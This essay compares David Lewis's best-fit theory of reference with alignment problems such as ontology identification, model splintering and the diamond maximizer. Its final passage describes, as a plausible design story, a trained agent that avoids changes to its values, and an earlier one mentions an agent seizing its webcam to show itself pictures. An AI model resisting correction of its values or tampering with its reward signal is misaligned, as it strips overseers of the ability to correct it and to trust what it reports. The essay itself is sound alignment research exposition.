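# Concept extrapolation and model splintering compared with best-fit reference

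## How a term can refer when its theory is false

Best-fit reference is the view in the philosophy of language that a term names whatever comes closest to fitting the theory in which people use it, provided that it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close. This view explains how people can talk about electrons or pain even though some of what they believe about them is false. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) gave it its best-known form in papers he published from 1970 onwards.

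Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, face a similar engineering problem. An AI system's goals and concepts are defined in terms of an ontology, the kinds of things and features in its model of the world. That model can change. For example, a system with a goal about diamonds, defined through carbon atoms, might adopt a physics in which atoms are no longer basic objects. Features that always occurred together in training can also stop occurring together in new situations. Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering, and calls extending a concept beyond it concept extrapolation.

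In both fields, a description has partly failed, and someone has to decide what, if anything, it still refers to. Lewis split that decision into separate conditions, so we can examine which of them any technical method checks.

### Why false theories are a problem

On a description theory of reference, a term gets its referent from the claims that people associate with it. "Jack the Ripper", for instance, names whoever committed certain murders. Devitt explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) why applying this idea to whole scientific theories causes problems. Scientists replace a theory partly because it describes the world inaccurately. If each term gets its referent from all of the theory's claims taken together, the terms of an inaccurate theory refer to nothing, and the people who believed in its entities were mistaken. Later scientists will probably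 replace today's theories too, so the terms in use now may also refer to nothing. According to Devitt, considerations like these led Thomas Kuhn and others to the radical position that each theory has a reality of its own.

Devitt suggests no longer tying each term to the whole theory, and perhaps explaining reference through causal links between words and things. Lewis instead kept the descriptions but no longer required them to fit perfectly.

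### The detective's story

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) explained his method with a story about a country-house murder. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and gives a long account of how X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. In his account, X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda seventeen years ago. On Tuesday night at 11:17, Y went to the attic and set a time bomb, and seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room and gave him the lead pipe.

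The listeners have not heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, at least not in this sense, and they can follow the story only because they understand all the other words. Lewis calls the new names T-terms, because a theory introduces them, and he calls the other words O-terms. O-terms are just old terms that people already understood (the "O" does not stand for "observational"), and they can include mathematical vocabulary or a connective such as "because".

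The detective could have told the same story without names, beginning with "There exist three people such that..." and using variables throughout. Philosophers call this version the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey, who proposed the technique. Lewis points out that the change matters little to the detective's audience, since this version explains the blood on the wallpaper just as well.

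Now suppose the listeners learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other trio. Those three are then the realizer of the theory (Lewis's word is "realization"), which means that the theory becomes true when their names replace its variables. The listeners have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, because the detective gave the three names their meanings by reserving them for the people who played the three roles.

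In symbols, write the theory as T[t], where t stands for the whole list of new terms. Replacing the terms with variables gives T[x], a formula that contains only old vocabulary. The Ramsey sentence is ∃x T[x], "there is at least one x that makes T true". Lewis then defines the new terms by the equation

t = ιx T[x]

where the symbol ι means "the one and only". The new terms name the members of the one and only list of things that satisfies the formula.

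Lewis cared about this because it bears on how mental states relate to brain states. If "pain" means the state that plays a certain causal role, and physiologists discover that a particular neural state plays that role, it follows logically that pain is that neural state. On Lewis's account, the meaning of the term and the facts settle such identifications, whereas many philosophers had assumed that scientists choose to make them because they simplify the overall theory.

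Sometimes nothing plays the role, and the term names nothing. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gives the example of phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning things give off. The theory of phlogiston comes nowhere near being true. Hilary Putnam had objected that on an account like this the terms of a refuted theory would lose their meaning. Lewis answered by comparing them to the phrase "the moon of Venus", which has a meaning because we know what it would name if Venus had a moon.

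### One little mistake

So far the method has no room for error. Suppose, Lewis says, that the detective got a single detail wrong, and Y went to the attic at 11:37, not at 11:17 as he said. Strictly, the story is then true of no one, but it would be absurd to clear Plum, Peacock and Mustard for that reason. If we delete or correct the wrong detail, the story is true of exactly those three, so the names X, Y and Z should still refer to them.

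A trio like this, which fits most of a theory that nothing fits perfectly, is a near-realizer. Lewis's general rule is that a theory's terms name its nearest realizer, provided that it is near enough and no other is equally near. A candidate can therefore fail because it fits badly, even if it fits better than every rival, or because a rival fits equally well, even if both fit very well.

Lewis says little about what makes one candidate nearer than another. In 1970 he described a near-realizer as something that makes true a theory obtained "by a slight weakening or a slight correction" of the original, but he did not say what makes a correction slight. In 1972 he remarked that the notion is hard to analyze but easy to understand, and put it aside as a complication, though he admitted that scientific theories are "often nearly realized but rarely realized". Near-realization is therefore the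 normal case for scientific theories. Ordinary listeners can probably manage without a definition when the error is twenty minutes on a clock. It is much less clear how they should judge a theory with errors throughout, and a machine would need an explicit measure of nearness.

Philosophers of science are still working out when a term from a false theory refers. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (2025), proposes a test for physics that does not rely on counting true claims. A term passes if we can specify its supposed referent within the range of conditions where the theory is empirically accurate. Rivat tries the test on simple models of Galilean and Newtonian gravitation. The proposal is attractive where a theory has a well-understood range of accuracy, but everyday words mostly lack one.

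### Requiring most of the platitudes

Lewis says that the story of a prehistoric genius who invented "pain" as a theoretical term is a myth, but he thinks it is a good one because the word works as it would if the story were true. In place of the detective's speech, he uses platitudes, the statements about a thing that ordinary users of its name commonly accept. For mental states, some platitudes describe how these states tend to cause further states and behavior, and others are simple classifications such as "toothache is a kind of pain". Lewis admits only statements that are common knowledge in a strong sense, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

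Some platitudes will turn out to be false. If the theory were a conjunction of all its platitudes, a single false one would leave it without a realizer. Lewis therefore suggests treating the theory as the claim that at least one combination of most of the platitudes is true. With five platitudes, where "most" means at least three, there are sixteen such combinations: ten with three members, five with four, and one with all five. Anything that satisfies any of them satisfies the theory, so the theory can still have a realizer when one or two platitudes are false.

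This device sets a threshold but does not rank the candidates that meet it. Two quite different things could each satisfy a different majority of the platitudes, and we would still need the rule about the nearest realizer to choose between them. Platitudes can also differ in weight. Lewis considers, without endorsing it, the supposition that some platitudes about introspection are so important that nothing violating them even nearly realizes common-sense psychology.

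It can also be unclear which assumptions belong to the theory that defines a term. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau 1996) asks what decides whether an assumption is part of the definition of "belief". In 1990 Stephen Stich and two colleagues argued that if the mind contains no states with a certain internal causal structure, then there are no beliefs. That follows only if the causal structure is part of what "belief" means. Stich later decided that there was no fact of the matter, and Papineau also concludes that the answer is indeterminate, for somewhat different reasons.

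Lewis noted in 1970 that adding claims to a theory makes it less likely that several things will fit it, but more likely that nothing will. If a vague description of a murderer fits half the guests, adding details can rule out some of them, but too many details may rule out everyone.

### Old terms that stay put

All of this assumes that the old words keep their meanings during the search. If the listeners could reinterpret "attic" and "lead pipe", they could make the detective's story true of anyone they liked. Lewis relied on this point in 1970 when he answered the philosopher John Winnie, who had proved that no scientific theory can have a unique realizer. Lewis accepted the proof but denied that it applied to his view, because Winnie had allowed the meanings of certain old terms, such as "is bigger than", to vary when people applied them to theoretical entities, and Lewis did not.

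Relying on old terms becomes a difficulty when there are none. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis compares adding a few new words to a language with trying to fix the reference of every word at once. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper", or a couple named Jack and Jill, by using words that already refer. But if someone applies the same method to the whole vocabulary, so that all our words refer to whatever would make our total theory true, the theory can hardly be false. Putnam had argued that almost any world allows countless interpretations on which almost any theory comes out true.

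Lewis concluded that something other than fit must constrain reference, and he favored a constraint on the referents themselves. Most collections one could define are jumbles. His example of a jumbled object consists of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Things and classes whose boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature are more eligible to be what a word refers to. Eligibility comes in degrees, and Lewis holds that it trades off against fit, so a word might refer to a much more natural candidate even if that candidate makes slightly fewer of our beliefs true.

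Someone must judge which candidates are natural, and Lewis gives no procedure for this. The problem is pressing for a system that replaces its entire world model at once, because few of its terms stay fixed while it looks for the referents of the others.

### When two candidates tie

Suppose two different trios, Plum, Peacock and Mustard and Green, White and Scarlet, fit the detective's story equally well. Lewis (1972) is "most inclined" to call the story false and to say that the names refer to nobody. The detective spoke as though each role had one occupant, so if two people fill a role, nobody is the occupant. The names are like "the moon of Mars", which refers to nothing because Mars has two moons. Lewis gives the same verdict when two near-realizers come equally close to fitting the story.

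Rudolf Carnap had proposed that when a theory has several realizers, its terms name the members of one of them, with nothing to determine which. In his earlier paper, Lewis objected that this makes the choice arbitrary. He thought scientists hope for unique realizers and have no good reason to give up that hope, so a theory with more than one has failed. He also regarded this as a testable claim about language. If an audience learned that two sets of things fitted a theory and still called the theory true, that would be evidence against his view.

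By 1984 Lewis had adopted a milder view. He held that if two imperfect candidates are about equally good and no other candidate beats them both, the term refers equally to both and its reference is indeterminate. He calls this indeterminacy moderate because the rival interpretations have much in common, and he thinks it undeniably exists. His example comes from the philosopher Hartry Field.

Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, discussed the word "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. They believed that an object's mass is the same for every observer, and also that its momentum equals its mass multiplied by its velocity. In Einstein's theory of relativity no single quantity does both jobs. Rest mass, also known as proper mass, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, which equals an object's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light,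 gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it depends on how fast the object is moving relative to the observer. If m₀ is the rest mass, v the speed and c the speed of light, then

relativistic mass = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

For an airliner, the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion. Newtonian physicists had no measurements that could distinguish them.

Field's answer was that "mass" partially denoted each of the two quantities. Koons (2003), in a review of Field's book *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, explains that a Newtonian claim is then wholly true if it holds of both rest mass and relativistic mass, and partly true if it holds of only one. For example, "a loaded cart has more mass than the same cart empty" is wholly true, while "momentum is mass times velocity" is partly true. A philosopher can therefore say that scientific knowledge accumulates across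 a revolution, because the wholly true claims all survive it. Koons calls Field's paper great and adds that Field has since disowned it.

Field continued to hold that reference can be indeterminate. His later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* applies this idea to "heavier than" as people used it before Newton. Those speakers dealt almost entirely with objects on the surface of the earth, where mass and weight correlate almost perfectly, so little in their usage could settle which of the two they meant. If one object has both more mass and more weight than another, it is determinately heavier in their sense. But Field holds that if an object on the moon has more mass and less weight than an object on earth, there is no fact about which is heavier in that sense.

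The case of "mass" may not be a tie, since some physicists think one of the two quantities is clearly better. Strassler, who writes about particle physics for a general audience, argues that relativistic mass lacks the properties claimed for it in many circumstances. For example, it does not always measure how hard an object is to accelerate. He says rest mass is unambiguous and causes no such trouble. That is a good reason for physicists to use rest mass today, but it bears only indirectly on what Newtonians were talking about, which depends on how well each quantity fits what they believed.

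The choice among these treatments matters to anyone who has to act on a term. If a tie means that the term refers to nothing, an instruction containing it never applies. If the term refers to both candidates, the instruction still applies where they agree, but not where they disagree. Armstrong's splintering is the counterpart of such a tie in a machine's concepts, and engineers presumably want to keep the part of the concept that still works.

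### What happens to the meaning afterwards

Once the listeners have identified Y as Peacock, they can correct the time to 11:37. Lewis asked in 1970 whether a term changes its meaning when people revise its theory in this way. One option is to redefine the term by each new version of the theory. Then meanings shift constantly without anyone noticing, and two scientists who disagree slightly about the value of a constant mean different things by the same words.

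The other option is to keep the original theory as the definition forever. That works only if near-realizers count, since everyone now believes the original theory is strictly false. It also has the odd consequence that a historian of physics may know more than a working physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis thought both options were defensible despite their drawbacks, but he hoped the truth lay somewhere in between. He admitted he did not know what an intermediate position would look like.

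### Moral words

In *Moral Functionalism*, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit extend Lewis's method from science and psychology to ethics. They treat ordinary moral opinion as a theory, which they call folk morality, and hold that moral terms get their meanings from their roles in it. On their view, an act is morally right if and only if it has the property that plays the "morally right" role. The theory's platitudes might include that it is usually wrong to break a promise and that the rightness of an act is a reason to do it. The old terms would include non-moral words for actions and their effects.

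People disagree about ethics far more than about whether toothache is a kind of pain. This makes it harder to say which moral statements are platitudes and to be confident that exactly one property comes closest to satisfying them.

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis proposed his own candidate for what the word "value" refers to. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it, meaning to desire to desire it, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. An obvious shortcoming of this candidate is that our dispositions could have been different, whereas many people think that genuine values could not have been.

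Lewis accepted the shortcoming. Strictly speaking, he thought, nothing meets all the conditions that people place on values, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie was right to call belief in them an error. Loosely speaking, an imperfect candidate can still have the name. Lewis regarded the choice between these two descriptions as mostly a matter of temperament. This makes the case awkward for the near-enough condition, because two people could agree on every fact about the candidate and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

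### The seven steps

Lewis did not set out his method as a procedure. The following division into seven steps is this report's own.

1. State the theory. Collect the platitudes and decide which of them help to fix the meaning of the term.
2. Fix the old terms. Settle which words already have meanings, and hold those meanings constant.
3. Generate candidates. Lewis's formula ranges over everything that exists, but a person or a machine has to think of the possibilities. The detective's audience at least had a guest list.
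4. Score fit. Work out how much of the theory each candidate makes true, and perhaps how natural a candidate it is.
5. Check for ties. This takes more than finding a good candidate. In one of Lewis's examples, biologists posit a hormone by describing its role; to be sure which substance it is, biochemists need to know that the gland in question secretes nothing else that would fit.
6. Check that the best candidate is near enough. If it is not, the term names nothing.
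7. Correct the theory. Drop or amend the claims that are false of the winner.

A method can carry out some of these steps and leave the others to its designers. It can also skip a step without anyone noticing. Steps 5 and 6 are the easiest to skip, because a search that just returns the highest-scoring candidate always returns something.

### A worked example

Suppose that the people of a village use the word "taint" for whatever is wrong with their well. They accept five platitudes about it:

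- (a) The taint is in the well water.
- (b) Anyone who drinks it falls ill within three days.
- (c) Boiling the water gets rid of it.
- (d) There is more of it in summer.
- (e) It makes the water bitter.

The old terms are words such as "water", "ill" and "summer". Chemists test the well and find three candidates: a bacterium, a magnesium salt, and a compound that an alga releases. Each platitude counts equally, and a candidate is near enough if it satisfies at least three of the five. The table shows which platitudes each candidate satisfies in three versions of the facts.

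| Candidate | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | a, c |
| Magnesium salt | a, e | a, e | a |
| Algal compound | a, d, e | a, b, d, e | a |

In version 1 the bacterium causes the illness. It satisfies four platitudes, the algal compound satisfies three and the salt two, so "taint" refers to the bacterium. The compound also reaches the pass mark of three, so a pass mark alone is not enough to determine what the word refers to. The villagers were wrong about the bitter taste, since the bacterium has none, but they can drop platitude (e) and keep using the word.

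The only change in version 2 is that the algal compound is also poisonous, so it now satisfies four platitudes, the same number as the bacterium. The word "taint" names nothing under Lewis's 1972 rule, but under his 1984 view it refers equally to the bacterium and the compound. Field's approach also lets us sort the villagers' claims. "There is more taint in summer" is wholly true, while "boiling gets rid of the taint" is only partly true, because boiling leaves the compound in the water, where it will still poison a villager who trusts the old platitude and drinks it.

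In version 3, the villagers were badly mistaken. Their illnesses had several unrelated causes, none of them in the well. The water is not bitter, and nothing in it varies with the season. The bacterium is harmless, but it is in the water and boiling does kill it. It therefore satisfies two of the five platitudes, more than any other candidate, but two are too few for "the taint" to refer to it, so the taint does not exist, just as phlogiston does not.

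### Features that always occur together

The problem with "heavier than" also arises in machine learning. Suppose engineers train a classifier to recognize cows, using photographs that show grass whenever they show a cow and never otherwise. A classifier that detects cows and one that detects grass would both match the label on every training photograph. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's answers are from the labels, and the loss is identical for both. Adding a million more photographs of the same kind would not change this. In Lewis's terms, the two candidates are tied, and both fit perfectly. Which one the engineers get depends on something other than the labels, such as the design of the network or which feature is easier for it to learn. A photograph of a cow on a beach would separate the candidates, but only if somebody labels it or gives the system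 some other reason to prefer one answer.

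## The diamond maximizer

More labels could settle what the cow classifier detects, but they would help less if the system replaced its whole model of the world with one in which nothing obviously corresponded to a cow. The best-known thought experiment about this case involves diamonds.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, asks for the specification of a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The programmer may assume a finite computer larger than any that could physically exist. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it has a crisp definition. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility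 of a whole history of the universe, the number the program tries to make as large as possible, is then

U = Σᵢ τᵢ

where τᵢ is the total time that carbon atom i spends in that condition, measured along the atom's own path through spacetime.

An early version of the article said three carbon atoms, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether it should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbors make graphite, so a program built to that version, with only the formula to go on, would have filled the universe with graphite. Ocean could correct the number because he knew other things about diamond and could tell what the word was meant to name, much as the detective's listeners can correct the time on the clock.

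Yudkowsky argues that the task remains very hard even though the goal is simple, so the complexity of human values cannot be the only obstacle to giving an AI system the right goal. He also describes an easier version in which the computer is outside the world it acts on, connected to it by fixed inputs and outputs, and there are no other agents like it. He thinks the main remaining difficulty in this version is ontology identification, the problem of linking a goal to a world model whose form the programmers cannot predict. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the problem people care about.

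Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two things programmers might not know. They might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there could be something more fundamental than quarks. Or they might know exactly what diamonds are but not how to find them in the agent's model.

### Looking for diamonds inside AIXI

The second kind of ignorance is easiest to see in AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI exchanges actions and percepts with its environment, and each percept consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take its actions as input and predict its percepts. It gives simpler programs more weight at the start, shifts weight towards those that predict well, and acts so as to maximize the reward it expects. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance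 in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the expected value of a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, in a form that we can write as

V(π) = Σₜ Σₕ γₜ · rₜ · ξ(h | π)

Here h runs over the possible histories of actions and percepts up to time t, and rₜ is the reward at the end of each history. The discount γₜ keeps the total finite, and ξ(h | π) is the probability the weighted mixture of programs assigns to h if the agent follows π. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, uses only programs shorter than l bits that finish within time t.

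Every quantity in this formula depends on what passes through the agent's inputs and outputs. To make the agent pursue diamonds, the programmers would have to replace rₜ with an amount of diamond, but they have nowhere to read that amount from. They know what a program's output means, because it predicts the data from the agent's webcam, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. A successful program might contain a model of the world accurate to the last atom, but nobody has specified the model's format.

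In an extreme example from Arbital, a program might predict the webcam data by simulating a large universe, finding an advanced civilization in it and inducing that civilization to make the predictions. To get a diamond count from this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thinking and look there for a concept resembling diamond. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds does not avoid the problem, because the agent could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures.

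Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, partly because alignment may call for a utility function that users can specify. These functions still assign utility to histories of actions and percepts. One could define a history's utility as the amount of diamond the agent should expect to exist given that history. But calculating this would require reading the amount of diamond off each program, which the programmers already could not do.

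The search cannot get past step 3 of the seven steps. The programmers have a precise theory of diamond, but they have no list of the objects in each program to draw candidates from.

### A universe of classical atoms

An obvious response is to allow only hypotheses that the utility function can read. Arbital describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not yet about nuclear physics. They build AIXI-atomic, whose only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms. In every simulation, a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

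For simplicity, the example assumes that the simulated physics reproduces everything the programmers have observed so far, using ad hoc rules if necessary. It also assumes that the agent has a fixed rule for translating events in a simulated universe into webcam data, for instance by converting the simulated light that reaches the camera.

The agent starts with a probability for each atomic universe and revises these probabilities as data arrive. For each available action, it counts the diamond-bound carbon atoms that would exist in each universe, weights each count by the probability of that universe, and adds up the weighted counts. It then takes the action with the highest total. As long as the evidence looks classical, this agent seems to be a diamond maximizer.

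Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. No universe of indivisible atoms explains them directly, and the agent cannot consider any other kind. The simplest hypothesis it has left is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the webcam. On this hypothesis, the diamonds in a jeweler's window are patterns in the computer's memory. These patterns contain no type-6 objects, so the agent gives them no value and tries instead to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the computer. Arbital does not predict how the agent would try to do this, but the agent would have no reason to make ordinary diamonds.

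Widening the hypothesis space is not enough to fix this. Suppose the agent can consider nuclear universes, but its utility function finds no type-6 objects in them and returns the same constant k for all of them. If p is the probability of an atomic universe and U(a) is the diamond that action a would produce in one, then

expected utility of a = p · U(a) + (1 − p) · k

The second term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice. Even if p is one in a billion, the agent will prefer an action that would make a single diamond in an atomic universe to one that would make a million in a nuclear universe. This is why Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as an agent that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

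The agent's goal closely resembles a term under the strict description theory that Lewis's account relaxes, because it makes no allowance for small errors. Unlike the detective's listeners, AIXI-atomic cannot accept a near-realizer, something that almost fits the description, so its choices depend on far-fetched worlds in which its description of carbon is exactly true.

The programmers wanted the agent to adopt nuclear physics and keep pursuing the same material. "Carbon atom" in its goal would then mean a nucleus with six protons, and "bound to" would mean sharing electrons. Attaching a goal written in an old ontology to the objects of a new one is called rebinding. Arbital reports no candidate formula for it, although Peter de Blanc had proposed an algorithm in 2011 for carrying a goal from one finite world model to another.

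Writing today's physics into the agent would only postpone the failure, since quantum fields might also turn out to rest on something else. The problem would probably arise even before the agent discovered new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an airplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about them, and a utility function that relied on the old representation would then no longer identify them. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems of differing difficulty and treats changes in the granularity of a model as one large category.

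### Searching by description

Arbital first suggests a compromise between AIXI, whose hypotheses can take any form, and AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses all share one rigid form. The agent could be limited to a language that can express any pattern of evidence but has a structure that programmers understand. One example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows running from causes at one moment to effects at the next. In such a model we can at least ask what caused a picture. A richer language might also include objects and categories, and the hope is that the best hypothesis in it would already contain a category for diamond.

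This hope can fail if the language has no natural way to describe the real world. The best hypothesis may then be a network that simulates some other program, and the representation of diamonds will be hidden inside that program, as it was in AIXI.

If the language does suit the world, the programmers still have to find the right category in it. They could inspect the model themselves, but they might have to do so again after every change. Arbital suggests writing a program that looks for diamond by its structure and running it again whenever the model changes. The program would look for something of this form:

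There are kinds W, X, Y and Z such that each W consists of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs close together, and shared Xs bind it to four other Ws arranged in a tetrahedron.

In our universe, W is carbon, the Xs are electrons, and the Ys and Zs are protons and neutrons. The program does not need these names or the locations of the corresponding objects in the model.

This is a Ramsey sentence. The remaining words, such as "made of", "close together" and "bound to", would have to serve as Lewis's old terms, but the search program cannot hold their meanings fixed as Lewis's listeners do. A new physics may represent composition and bonding differently, so the program has to find those relations as well as the things they relate.

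If the relations can be anything, almost anything will fit. For example, suppose each household in a pen-pal club owns six cups, six plates and six spoons and writes to four other member households. If "made of" is read as "owns", "bound to" as "writes to", and the remaining words equally loosely, the households count as carbon atoms, even though only the numbers have kept their meaning. Winnie's proof and Putnam's argument relied on the same freedom, and Lewis's replies depended on restricting it.

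A structured hypothesis language is one way to restrict the agent's hypotheses, because its designers can build in terms like "cause" or "part" and hold them fixed. But each built-in term is an assumption about the world that could be wrong. AIXI-atomic failed because its entire vocabulary was fixed. AIXI had no fixed vocabulary beyond its inputs and outputs, so no description of diamond could be applied to its hypotheses. An intermediate vocabulary may be rich enough to describe diamond and general enough to still apply when the agent discovers new physics. Causation and composition are reasonable guesses for what it should include, though even "made of" is hard to apply when particles are excitations of fields.

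The map with several levels is another possible source of old terms. An agent that thinks of diamond as a hard, sparkling material, and separately believes that this material consists of carbon atoms, could replace the second belief and keep the first. Its everyday concepts would then play the same role as "attic" in the detective's story. According to Arbital, there was no known formal theory of how an agent would reason with such a map, even with unlimited computing power.

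### Searching by cause, and asking the programmers

Arbital also suggests identifying diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The programmers would give the agent a set of labeled images and have it look in its model for their source. This needs no description of diamond's structure, and it resembles causal theories of reference.

It also inherits a problem from those theories, because every picture has many causes. The light reflected from the stone, the stone itself, and the geological pressure that formed it all cause the picture. Several sets of images, chosen so that their only common cause is diamond, might narrow this down, but nobody has stated a rule that would pick out only diamond.

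Arbital also describes a stranger failure, which it calls Christiano's hack. A sophisticated enough agent might consider that distant superintelligences exist. One of these could run a great many simulations of agents in the agent's exact position, all seeing the same pictures. The agent would have no evidence that it was not one of the simulated agents, so the most probable cause of its pictures would be whatever the superintelligence chose to put there.

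Either kind of search can return several matches. The agent could treat them as rival possibilities and optimize for a weighted mixture, but Arbital suggests it would do better to ask its programmers, especially when the matches call for different plans. This amounts to checking for ties (step 5) and letting people settle them, whereas Lewis settled them by a general rule.

However, the agent has to identify the programmers before it can ask them. If its goal describes them as beings made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, then it can no longer identify either the programmers or diamonds, so it can't repair the failure by asking. The designers could instead define a programmer as whoever types on a particular keyboard, but then the agent would defer to anyone who used that keyboard. A structural or causal description, such as "the agents that caused this code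 to exist", raises the same questions as the corresponding description of diamond.

One unsigned comment on the Arbital article rejects its framing of this difficulty. The commenter argues that an agent must have learned what a programmer is by some method, and can presumably use the same method under a new physics. Its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to should change along with its other beliefs. On this view, the problem arises only because the toy example tempts people to write in the definition of diamond by hand. The commenter adds that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, independently had the same response.

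The objection is a good argument against hand-written definitions, which Arbital also advises against, but it is less persuasive as a general answer. A learning method will return some referent for "programmer" in the new model, but it may not be the right one. That depends on how the method generalizes, and the cow classifier shows that a perfect record on past examples does not guarantee correct generalization.

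### Is carbon-14 carbon?

Suppose the search goes well and the agent discovers that carbon nuclei have six protons. It then discovers neutrons. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight. Carbon-14 is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same kinds of bonds. The old goal didn't mention neutrons because its designers had never heard of them.

Chemists before nuclear physics generally held that all atoms of an element have the same weight, and that atoms which behave alike in every chemical reaction belong to the same element. These two platitudes now favor different candidates for the reference of "carbon". If "carbon" names every nucleus with six protons, the platitude about chemical behavior is true and the one about weight is false. If it names only nuclei with six protons and six neutrons, the reverse holds. Field's example of "mass" has the same form,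 and which candidate fits best depends on how much each platitude counts.

Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, which he could write only because he already knew about neutrons. But the structural search quoted above, read strictly, requires six of each particle and so accepts only carbon-12. About 1.1 percent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. An atom deep inside an ordinary diamond would pass the test only if it and its four neighbors were all carbon-12, which has a probability of about 0.989⁵, or 95 percent. The search would therefore reject about one atom in twenty, and a maximizer that used it might take real diamonds apart to rebuild them without carbon-13.

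Arbital concludes that rebinding is partly a decision about values. The agent can learn from physics how carbon-14 differs from carbon-12, but not whether that difference should matter to it. Whether a chimpanzee is a person is the same kind of question, with much more at stake. Arbital suggests that it may be possible to separate out a formal part of the problem, in which the agent attaches its goal at least to carbon-12 and refers the borderline cases to someone else. The agent would then act where the candidates agree, which is the part of an indeterminate term that Field's treatment preserves. It would lose little by doing this with diamonds, since almost all carbon is carbon-12.

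### Heat and caloric

Yudkowsky gives a general principle for such cases in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. By default, learning what something consists of should not change how much we value it. He imagines a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake, and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could despair because the universe contains no fundamental heat. He thinks they should instead conclude that heat is real and consists of moving particles, and keep valuing it.

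His argument is addressed to someone who has not yet decided whether to stop caring about warmth or to care about particle motion. It appeals to the intuition that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere would be a strange way to resolve the confusion. He does not claim that logic requires caring about particle motion, since an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is also consistent. Lewis could accept that a term such as "phlogiston" names nothing, because a chemist can stop using it. But if the term that defines an agent's only goal names nothing, the agent has no reason to do anything.

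The principle is harder to apply when the old concept splits in two. If the species had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, it would learn that they are physically unrelated. Yudkowsky's default is that both keep their value, though he allows that the discovery might reasonably change how people feel about one of them. This is a third way to treat a tie, in which both candidates keep the value and no one concludes that the word is defective.

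He also considers people who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and came to value the fluid itself. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they could give up on warmth or look for whatever most resembles the fluid, which he suggests might be electricity. He prefers that they go back to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the theory and attach those to particle motion.

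One difficulty with step 1 of the search, as the example shows, is that the winning candidate depends on which theory we start from. Electricity may be the nearest thing to the caloric theory, but particle motion fits the everyday platitudes about warmth much better, for instance that fires give it off and that it melts ice. The near-enough condition would probably stop the search for caloric before it reached electricity, but it would not by itself send anyone back to the older platitudes. People can go back because they still have the feelings that came before the theory. AIXI-atomic has nothing comparable, because its goal was only ever a count of type-6 objects.

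### Training a concept instead of defining one

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed an approach that does not use a written definition of diamond. It starts with a large network that has learned to predict images and text, so the network probably already has a concept of diamond close to the human one. Trainers teach it to move around by having it imitate people, then reward it for approaching diamonds. They also penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and white shiny objects that are not diamonds, so that "go to shiny things" does not earn the same reward. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 such encounters.

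Turner expects this to produce what he calls a diamond shard, a learned influence on the agent's decisions that becomes active when the agent represents a diamond as nearby. Later tasks, such as mazes and games, also end at a diamond, so training keeps strengthening the shard as the agent becomes more capable. Eventually the agent understands its own training and avoids changes to its values that would lead to fewer diamonds, because it judges those changes by its current values. Turner aims for an agent that makes a great many diamonds, and he thinks a pure maximizer of any single quantity is an unnatural thing to try to build. He offers this account as a plausible story, not a report of an experiment.

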